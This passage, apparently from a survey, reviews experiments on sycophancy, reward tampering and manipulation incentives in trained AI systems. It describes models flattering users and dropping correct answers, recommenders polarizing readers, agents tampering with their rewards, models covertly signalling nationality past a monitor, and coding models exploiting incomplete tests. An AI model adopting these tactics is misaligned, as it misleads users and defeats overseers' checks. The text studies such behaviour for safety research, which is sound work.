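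| Sycophancy score (%) | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
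| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In every comparison, the score after instruction tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

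The raters therefore don't account for most of the sycophancy in these families, though tests of the final models alone could suggest that they do. But human approval may have influenced the models earlier than the table suggests. Much of the instruction-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, and a model trained to imitate their answers can pick up their tendencies. Yang and colleagues couldn't measure this effect, and their models are small.

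Sycophancy also takes more than one form. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. When a prompt included someone's claim about the answer, even the base models shifted towards it, and they shifted further if the claim came from a professor than if it came from a stranger known to be unreliable. When a user objected to a model's answer without giving a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept their answers. Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, however sure it had been. The final versions gave up between 6% and 52% of the correct answers they had been most sure of, and most of them gave up more than half of those they had been unsure of.

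The tendency to give in was already present after instruction tuning. In the Tülu 3 family it was strongest at that point, and preference training reduced it. The high base-model scores in the first rows of the table don't necessarily contradict these results, because the users in those tests escalated from simple objections to arguments and citations, and a base model that resists a bare "are you sure?" may still give in to a citation.

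Preference training can greatly increase sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 dropped a correct answer under pressure, using questions that all the paper's models initially got right. The rate rose from 12% after instruction tuning to 32% after preference training. For about half of the preference data, the developers had simply treated a large model's answer as better than a much smaller model's. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels to favor the small model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

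The swap is a strong test because the prompts and answers stayed the same and only the direction of the preference changed. It shows that preference training caused the increase, but not that anyone had rewarded flattery. No person had judged those pairs, and the data contained no clear examples of a model giving in to a user who was wrong. When tested, the large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in, and the trained model somehow picked up this difference from answers about other things. So preference training can greatly increase sycophancy even when no rater prefers sycophantic answers. Blank and colleagues also found that sycophancy fell slightly when the official Tülu 3 model went through preference training, in line with the first group of rows in the table.

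What approval itself adds depends on whether the reward favours agreement on a given prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for an idealized optimizer. If π₀ is the starting model, r the reward and β the strength of optimization, the trained model gives reply y to prompt x with probability

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

In the simplest case, every reply that agrees with the user's mistake has reward r₁ and every reply that corrects it has reward r₀. Then

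odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(β(r₁ − r₀))

With β = 1 and an advantage of 1 for agreement, training would raise a model's rate of agreement from 10% to 23%, or from 50% to 73%. If correction had the same advantage instead, 50% would fall to 27%. Training on approval therefore multiplies a tendency the model already has, so the final rate depends heavily on the rate before training.

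To test whether real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts that contained a user's mistake. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several replies to each prompt from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. This increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it where the reward favoured correction. As with gameable and non-gameable users, the same model's behaviour shifted in opposite directions under different feedback, but here the preference for agreement came from trained reward models rather than from an instruction the experimenters wrote.

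## Experiments that remove the influence channel

In Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy conversations, gameable and non-gameable users rewarded opposite advice, but both groups reacted to what the model told them. A baseline without the influence channel needs a second training run in which the rater can't react in the relevant way. Researchers have mostly tried this in small artificial worlds, where they can remove a causal link by changing a line of code, and more recently with language models.

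### A definition that calls for a second training run

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define manipulation by a comparison of this kind. They consider recommenders that choose political articles and earn reward when the user clicks. As in the earlier recommender example, the graph admits an incentive to control the user's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans call such control user tampering. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if there is at least one state s in which

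π(s) ≠ π′(s)

Here s is the record of past recommendations and clicks, π is the policy that the recommender learned, and π′ is the policy that the same learning process would have produced if recommendations didn't affect the user's later preferences.

As the trust example showed, a system can have the incentive without meeting a definition of this kind. Taken literally, the definition is also too easy to meet, because learning involves chance and even two policies trained in the same world will usually differ in some rarely visited state. An experimenter would have to train several policies in each world and check whether policies from different worlds differ more than policies from the same world. The definition also counts restraint as exploitation, since a recommender that withholds an article to avoid spoiling the user's taste for later ones behaves differently from π′.

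### A recommender that polarizes its readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a recommender that chooses among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It makes 30 recommendations to a user and gets a reward of 1 for each click. They trained it on five simulated users, without telling it which user it was serving:

| User | Clicks on left-wing articles | Clicks on centrist articles | Clicks on right-wing articles |
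|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Articles from the opposing side polarize these users. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps that chance at 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on studies of social media in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization, but simplified it heavily.

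With left-wing users, the trained recommender went through three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mainly centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on. It followed the same pattern with right-wing users, with left and right swapped, and with users who had not appeared in training.

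A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. For the strong left-wing user, a right-wing article gets 0.3 fewer clicks on average than a left-wing one, so showing seven of them loses about 2.1 clicks. If those seven articles raised the chance of a click on left-wing articles from 40% to the 75% limit, 15 later left-wing articles would bring 5.25 more clicks. If the user's preferences couldn't change, the recommender would lose the 2.1 clicks and gain nothing.

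Kasirzadeh and Evans don't report training π′, the policy that their definition requires. They compare the trained recommender with one that chooses at random throughout and one that chooses at random for the first third of the session, then shows only articles from the source with the most clicks per article. Neither comes from the same learning process, and both act on users who can still be polarized. The second shows a left-wing user about three right-wing articles by chance in its first ten choices, so it also benefits from polarization, though less deliberately. It got about as much reward as the trained recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative policy although other policies got nearly as much reward. The result also means that deliberate polarization added little reward over a crude alternative.

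The missing run would have been easy to add by setting the polarization factor to 1. Its result is fairly predictable, since an optimal recommender has no reason to keep showing right-wing articles to someone it has identified as left-wing if those articles don't change them. But a learned policy may not be optimal. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably approaches the optimal policy, whereas the neural-network version used in industry might settle on a harmless policy even when a manipulative one would earn more reward. The proof requires many visits to every state. Here the state is a record of articles and clicks, which can take about 1.9 million values over 30 recommendations. The proof also requires the state to contain everything relevant to the future, but this record leaves out the order of events and the user's current preferences. A run without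 polarization would have shown how many of the odd recommendations came from incomplete learning.

The centrist user partly fills the gap, because the polarization rule doesn't apply to them and the recommender can't shift their preferences. It mostly showed them the centrist articles they liked from the start. Since the same policy served every user, this counts against the idea that training had produced a general habit of showing people articles they dislike. But it doesn't establish Kasirzadeh and Evans's claim that the recommender recognized its lack of influence over centrists. The centrist also had different tastes from the other users, and a recommender that had only learned which sequence of articles goes with which pattern of early clicks would behave the same way. A better comparison would be a left-wing user with the usual click rates whose preferences never change. The recommender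 couldn't distinguish this user from an ordinary left-wing one at first, so the comparison would again require separate training.

### Rating one action while taking another

Instead of making the rater impossible to influence, a designer can stop the system from benefiting when it does influence the rater. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, do this by asking for a rating of one action while the system takes another. Approval here is a rater's judgement of how good an action would be in the long run, so the system only needs to maximize the approval of its present action. In each situation s, the method works as follows:

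1. The policy π draws an action a, which the system takes, and independently draws a second action k, called the query.
2. Action a leads to a new situation s′, in which the feedback may be corrupted by an amount c(s′).
3. The rater's true approval of the query is δ(s, k), but the system receives δ(s, k) + c(s′).
4. Training makes k more likely in proportion to the rating received, by changing the policy's parameters in the direction (δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s).

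The symbol ∇ log π(k | s) stands for the direction in which the parameters have to move to make k more likely. Because s′ depends on a, and a and k are independent, the average change splits into two parts:

E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last factor is zero. The probabilities of all possible queries always add up to 1, so no change of parameters can make every query more likely, and

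E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

Only the first part remains, the change training would make if nobody could corrupt the feedback. Corruption still adds noise to individual updates, but on average it doesn't favour any action. In ordinary training k and a are the same action, so the average doesn't split into two parts, and an action that corrupts its own rating benefits from the corruption.

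The argument assumes that corruption adds the same amount whatever the query. With invented numbers, suppose the policy works half the time and tampers the other half. The rater's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and taking the tampering action adds 10 to the rating.

| Feedback | Average rating of working | Average rating of tampering | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rated action is the one taken | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 | Tampering |
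| Independent query, tampering raises every rating | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Working |
| Independent query, tampering raises only ratings of tampering | 1 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Tampering |

In the last row, the system tampers in a way that specifically makes tampering look good. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and say their assumption is too strong for many real settings. But the method can still help if the system rarely takes these actions. If it tampers with probability q, tampering gets an average rating of 10q, which is below the rating of working when q is less than 0.1.

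The assumption also limits what decoupling can do about fooled raters. If a chatbot puts a rater in a generous mood, all ratings rise about equally, and decoupling would remove the benefit to the chatbot. But a persuasive wrong answer raises mainly its own rating. The rater has to read a queried text to rate it, so a misleading one can fool them whether or not the system also sends it to a user.

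Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D world built with REALab, the platform for studying tampering. An agent collects apples worth 1 point each. It can also unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10, and collecting that apple ends the episode. The distance between two blocks in the same world encodes the agent's rating, so the agent can change the rating by pushing a block. An episode counts as tampering if the rating the agent receives ever differs from the true one by more than 10.

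| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The first two rows are nearly a severed-channel comparison. The task and the basic learning algorithm are the same, and the blocks are present in both, but in the second row moving them has no effect on the reward. The 6% rate in that row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks by accident. The other 72 percentage points in the first row are hard to explain except by the reward for moving the blocks. Uesato and colleagues trained the first agent for longer, and its tampering rate varied by 20 points across three runs,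 but neither could account for a gap this large.

Decoupling was responsible for only part of the improvement in the table. Plain approval, in which the agent receives a rating of the action it takes and training ignores later rewards, reduced tampering from 78% to 18% or 26%. These agents didn't seek out the blocks, but they threw the ones they came across on the way to an apple. Decoupling then removed another 12 or 14 points. With policy gradients, the method for which the derivation above holds, the rate equaled that of the agent whose rewards were out of reach.

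Tampering depends on the learning algorithm as well as the feedback. The Q-learning version has to correct for some actions appearing as queries more often than others. When Uesato and colleagues left out this correction, tampering rose from 12% to 19% under the same feedback rule.

Punishing the agent for tampering worked much worse than removing the benefit. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every tampering episode of an agent it hadn't seen before, then added a penalty based on the detector to the ordinary rewards. The agent trained with this penalty tampered in 84% of episodes. It learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without being detected. Training with the filter in the booking conversations likewise produced a version of the behaviour that the filter missed.

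The experiment is strong evidence that agents can learn through ordinary training to use a channel that influences their own reward, and that closing the channel stops this. It is weaker evidence about people, because the approval came from a program trained on the true rewards, so it was accurate, and the agents influenced a pair of blocks rather than a person. A human rater would also have to judge queries the system never carried out, which requires imagining their consequences.

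### Giving no credit for later reward

The approval agents tampered less partly because they had nothing to gain from setting up opportunities for later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this into a training method and tried it on language models. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the action at step i more likely if it leads to a high sum of present and later rewards. MONA uses only the present reward and an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later:

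ordinary training: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA: rᵢ + approvalᵢ

Farquhar and colleagues use the path criterion to derive MONA's effect on incentives. Under ordinary training, a path runs from an action through every later state to a later reward. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the action, so the graph admits no incentive to control later states. It still admits an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a human overseer believe that the action will turn out well. MONA therefore doesn't remove a chatbot's incentive to flatter its rater within a single reply.

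In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash turned a description of a programming problem into ten tests and then wrote a program to pass them. The first step earned a reward if another model judged the tests correct, and the second if the program passed them. Neither reward depended on how well the tests covered the problem, so a model could write trivial tests and then an equally trivial program. Ordinary training produced this behaviour after about 500 updates. For a problem about sorting lists, the model wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. Training with MONA used the same feedback but did not reward the tests for the program's later success. The resulting models earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

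In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, always predicted the "correct" decision, while their finances predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. Ordinarily trained models exceeded 0.4 without mentioning it. They described the finances of English applicants more negatively, and the tone influenced their decisions. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinarily trained model's reward dropped sharply, but the MONA model's reward stayed about the same.

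In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still conveyed nationality through tone. The researchers think Gemini already tended to avoid the subject before this training, and that this affected what it tried. The reward for correct decisions explains why the summaries carried information about nationality, but the monitor doesn't explain why they carried it covertly. Without the accidental run, the experiment would have looked like clear evidence that the models had learned to hide nationality from the monitor.

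The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a puzzle on a grid of 16 squares. An agent gets a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block its view with one box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box, as intended |
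|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, with approval based on the intended behaviour | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, with the best of Heath's learned overseers | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows recheck existing results and are not an independent replication. For the third, Heath trained a simple program to predict which actions lead to the intended behaviour and used its predictions as approval. The agent never blocked the camera, but it also usually failed at the task. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most setups only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval keeps MONA safe.

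Farquhar and colleagues tested the channel more directly in another experiment on the loan task, where they kept the short-sighted training but changed the source of the approval. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the summary earned approval if that decision was correct. Training still gave the summary no credit for the model's own later decision, but a path now led from the summary through the fixed copy's decision to the reward. With this path open, the covert use of nationality returned, so short-sightedness alone didn't prevent it. The new approval also carried more information than the old one, because it depended on whether the decision was correct, but that information reached the summary through the same path.

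Farquhar and colleagues also had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They predicted that the agents would take turns winning at very low prices under ordinary training and compete under MONA, but the agents ended up competing under both. The ordinary agents sometimes tried to collude, for instance by telling each other their limits, but never settled on it. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents over long episodes. That may be correct, but a similar explanation could be given for any failed prediction. The result does show that agents can fail to learn an available way to get more reward.

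### Influence that remains without an incentive

Cutting a channel removes the benefit of influencing a person, but not necessarily the influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, examine this difference. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what values it should have and if a system that tries to change it could easily do harm. A person's political opinions are an example. Their method gives an action the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action:

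U_{Z_ā, a}

Here a is the action taken, ā is the default action, and Z_ā is the delicate state that the default action would have produced. The same kind of swap defines an instrumental control incentive, but here it is the training objective.

In Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's smallest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person and takes the short way. If the default leaves the person on the path, the new objective gives the short way no points for as long as they would have been standing there, so the agent goes the long way round. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes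 pushed the person in by accident and then used the open path, and its average score rose to 1.43.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's second experiment simulates a content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and satisfied users return more often. Neural networks learn to predict what users will click on, and at intervals copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and tried three defaults: preferences stay as they were at the start, they follow a simple rule, or they develop as they would under random recommendations. On average over 100 runs, all three defaults slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy.

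But preferences still drifted. They drifted somewhat even under a recommender that chose articles at random and learned nothing, because any article makes its topic more attractive. An accurate recommender shows people their favourite topics more often, which strengthens those preferences faster, whether or not the recommender gains from doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They know of no general way to prove that a state is stable.

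If a chatbot makes its users more trusting, some of the change may be a side effect of giving good answers. A policy trained without the influence channel shows how large that side effect is, just as the 6% in the apple world shows how often agents bump into the blocks. To measure the side effect, the experimenter has to cut the channel only during training, then test the policies trained with and without it on users whose preferences can change. Users with fixed preferences would hide the side effect.

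It is hard to train on a path-specific objective with real people. Except for effects within a single step, no experiment can determine the required quantity without further assumptions, because it combines a person's reaction to one series of recommendations with the opinions they would have formed after another. A simulation can calculate both, but with people a designer has to rely on a model of how opinions develop, and the baseline will be wrong if that model is wrong.

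### What else changes when the channel is cut

These methods change more than the influence channel. MONA shortens the horizon over which the agent is trained to maximize reward, which also removes any benefit from honest planning. In the programming task, for example, good tests might help the model write a good program later, but MONA gives no credit for that. If an agent trained this way stops manipulating people, the reason may be that manipulation no longer benefits it, or that it can't learn plans that take more than one step. The loan experiment with the fixed copy partly separates these explanations, because it kept the horizon short but reopened a path. It would also be useful to run the opposite experiment, with full credit for later reward and only the rater's state held fixed.

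The two runs may also receive different information. Decoupled approval came from a program that had already learned the apple task from true rewards, so the approval agents received guidance that the ordinary agent lacked. This difference can't explain the 78%, because the agent with rewards out of reach had no such guidance and did best of all. Farquhar and colleagues avoided the problem in their language-model experiments by using the same feedback in both conditions. In Camera Dropbox, however, the approval came from a policy that already pushed in exactly one box, and following it solved most of the problem.

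Cutting a channel can also make learning harder or easier. Heath's agent looks safe if one counts only blocked cameras, but its low rate of intended behaviour is a sign that something else went wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues removed approval from MONA entirely, the agent could learn the task only with a longer horizon. Context swapping, which moves recommenders between groups of users during training, initially reduced drift partly because it slowed learning. Experimenters should therefore compare policies both after equal amounts of training and when they do the intended task about equally well.

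An agent that never blocks the camera may simply not have discovered the trick. Starting from a policy that already exploits the channel rules out this explanation. Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the trick in about as many steps as it had needed to learn the task from scratch.

Disconnecting the reward from the system's answers entirely is a simpler approach, but it can also affect how fast the system learns later. Psychologists do something similar in experiments on learned helplessness, in which one animal can control what happens to it and a second, *yoked* animal gets the same treatment whatever it does. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, applied this design to language models. In each pair, two copies of a model started from identical weights and received the same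 rewards, but the rewards depended only on the first copy's answers. The copy with control later learned a new task faster in every pair. Copies trained without any reward signal learned about as fast as the yoked ones, so the difference was mostly a benefit of control rather than damage from lacking it.

A yoked copy is therefore a poor baseline for removing the influence channel if the yoke applies to the whole reward. The copy's answers can then no longer affect its reward through the rater's trust or through their own quality, and it may learn more slowly. Yoking only the rater's state would be more useful. A simulated rater would judge each answer on its merits, but the rater's level of trust would follow a recording from another run. The system would face the same levels of trust as its twin, at the same times, without being able to affect them.

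For a chatbot whose raters can come to trust it, this suggests four training runs with the same starting model, questions and total number of ratings:

| Run | Rater's trust | Credit for later ratings | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open channel | Responds to the chatbot's answers | Yes | The behaviour to explain |
| Fresh raters | Stays at its starting level | Yes | The effect of being able to change trust |
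| Yoked trust | Follows a recording from the first run | Yes | The effect of high trust from that of winning it |
| Short horizon | Responds to the chatbot's answers | No | The effect of planning ahead |

If bluffing appears only in the first run, the chatbot probably bluffs because it can win trust and use it later. If bluffing also appears with yoked trust but not with fresh raters, high trust is enough to make bluffing worthwhile, as it was for the boastful system when trust was fixed at a high level. If bluffing appears in all four runs, it has another cause, perhaps that raters reward confident prose whatever they think of its source.

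The second run could also be done with people if each rater judged only one answer. Trust then couldn't build up from answer to answer, but a single answer could still mislead its reader. To prevent that too, the experimenter would have to show raters something the chatbot can't influence, such as the result of a hidden test or the original document with false quotations marked. This would also teach the chatbot more about which answers are correct. A fifth run could teach it the same things through separate training examples while leaving its raters as easy to mislead as before.

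## How results depend on optimization strength and capability

If the chatbot never bluffs in any of these runs, even when its answers can win the rater's trust, it may be because bluffing would not have earned more reward. It may also be that bluffing would have earned more, but training was too short or the model too weak to discover this. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced terms that distinguish these possibilities.

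### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance, for example by increasing its reward. It is *revealed* to a learning algorithm if the algorithm, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

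If a recommender is scored on how well it predicts clicks, and some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive the others away because that would improve the score. The incentive is hidden from an algorithm that learns only from the current click, because it doesn't learn how its choices affect who comes back tomorrow. A different algorithm might reveal the incentive, but the recommender still might not pursue it, because working out which articles drive people away could be too difficult, or changing the remaining users' interests could improve the score more.

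A causal diagram can help researchers determine whether an incentive is present, but in an experiment they can observe only whether a system pursues it. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system may fail to pursue an incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or chance, so its good behaviour doesn't show that the incentive was hidden. They therefore built two environments so simple that they could be confident a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on parts of a program.

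### Two unit tests

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, at every step, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction at any single step is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, A will be zero at the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the whole variance of A from the expected loss at the next step. If that variance is greater than 0.25, a learner that took the future into account would keep predicting just above 0.5 for B. This would make its own task easier, much as a chatbot might make its rater easier to please.

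The second test is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 1/2 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should defect. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects, because this means training has somehow favoured a move for its later benefit.

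Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but many now failed. Failures were more common with larger populations (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and shorter intervals between selections. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner that does well and gets copied, and shorter intervals allow more rounds of selection.

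Krueger and colleagues identify two mechanisms that can lead learners to cooperate. First, if the interval between selections lasts several steps, a learner that cooperates early is in a better position by the time of selection. They checked this with a different outer loop that maximized total reward over the interval, and found cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Population-based training, however, caused failures even with one-step intervals, because of a correlation between past and present moves. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so it probably gets 0 now, while a steady defector gets −1/2. Selection therefore favours cooperators, although cooperating lowers the reward for the current move. A short-sighted form of Q-learning with no outer loop failed through a similar correlation in 10 of 30 runs, but only after the researchers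 chose its starting position and first memory to make this possible.

These failures affect how to draw the causal diagram. As with a reward model that developers keep refitting, the diagram has a path only if the decision node represents the whole policy, which also determined the previous move, rather than a single move. A diagram therefore has to cover everything that selects among policies, including any outer loop. For example, a company adds an outer loop when it trains several versions of a chatbot and releases the one users like best, whatever reward each version was trained on.

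### A threshold in a simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender much like the one Farquhar, Carey and Everitt used to study delicate preferences. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and satisfied users return more often. Any recommender therefore changes its users, and the researchers tested whether adding an outer loop that selects among recommenders would increase the change. In 20 trials with populations of 20 recommenders, selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and interests changed more overall. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, those trained with selection changed their users less than the others when accuracy was below 60% and more when it was above. The researchers conclude that only relatively strong recommenders could take advantage of the incentive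 to change users.

The threshold is suggestive, but accuracy is hard to interpret as a measure of optimization strength here. The simulated audience often shrank to a single type of user, which makes clicks easier to predict, so changing the users can cause high accuracy as well as require it. Varying something fixed before training, such as the size of the recommender's neural network, would avoid this problem.

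The researchers also tried to hide the incentive again with context swapping, which runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to the next learner in that copy, so selection favours it less. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although populations of 10 with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the recommender simulation, it had no significant effect on how much selection changed the users. The copies become less alike as their audiences change, so a recommendation that works in one may be wrong in another. A method that hides an incentive in a very simple environment may therefore fail in a slightly more complicated one.

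### When the absence of fooled raters is informative

If no raters are fooled in an experiment, that is good evidence against an incentive to fool them only if the learner could have found a way to do it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that such an incentive is present, and that no rater would be fooled without one. If the learner would find a way to fool raters 90% of the time when the incentive is present, seeing no fooled raters should lower the researcher's estimate to 9%. If it would find a way only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall to just 49%.

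Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy tries, so training can easily miss rare strategies. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports data from 325 training runs on coding problems, with more than 19.3 million sampled programs, or about 59,000 per run. A run of that size would almost certainly contain a trick that the model used once in 10,000 attempts. If the model used the trick once in a million attempts, only about 6% of runs would contain it, and training in the rest would have nothing to reinforce.

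*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case in which a long series of honest results was misleading. Klissarov and colleagues trained agents to reach a character called the Oracle in NetHack, a dungeon game. Their agent skipped the dangerous journey by taking drugs and hallucinating that it had reached the Oracle. Earlier algorithms tested in the same environment had not found this loophole. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that their reward model, derived from a language model's assessments of progress in the game, led the agent to explore more deeply.

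An experiment can also stop too soon. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs, using rewards from an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. For example, a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything. They call an output a hack if it passes these tests but fails the complete ones. In the main model, with 14 billion parameters, hacks didn't stay above a quarter of outputs until about step 164. An experiment that stopped at step 100 would have found performance on the complete tests at its peak of 49%, but by the end of training it had fallen to 12%.

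Correcting the reward can make a model look honest without removing what it has learned. At about step 180, when 40% of outputs were hacks, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and trained the copy on the complete tests. Its hack rate dropped to 3%. When they brought back the faulty tests 80 steps later, hacks reached 25% of outputs in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A test of behaviour alone would have missed what the model still knew while it was behaving well. For about 73% of a fixed set of hacks, it could explain that the program was wrong and how the program would pass incomplete tests anyway.

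Honest behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, either. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave models access to a file system with a hidden file containing the solution to a word game. Models that used the file often played several games first, so a test with a single game would have missed many of them. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 never used it in these sessions, but on the wider benchmark they exploited bugs in the games' source code in 50% and 40% of sessions, respectively.

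Chance also affects when hacking begins. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of a model's sampled outputs are hacks. They found that onset varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random seeds, and models that hacked more before training didn't always reach it sooner. For eight training setups, they compared the median onset in five runs with the median in five other runs of the same setup, and the two differed by 24% on average. Researchers who run each condition only once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the channel, or miss a real effect.

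A researcher who finds that raters were not fooled can strengthen the result by showing that a successful strategy for fooling them existed. They can write misleading answers by hand and check that these earn more reward than the trained policy's answers. They can also start from a policy that already misleads raters, as Farquhar and colleagues did with the blocked camera. If the behaviour disappears while the channel is open, the incentive was probably weaker than one would expect from the diagram. The ten-step conversations with simulated users had no such check.

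### Measuring false approval at several doses

When toxicologists suspect that a substance causes harm, they compare the effects of different doses. For fooled raters, the dose is optimization strength, and a dose-response experiment would measure false approval after several lengths of training, with several numbers of sampled answers per question and with models of several sizes. At every dose, it would train one group of policies with the influence channel and one without it, and calculate

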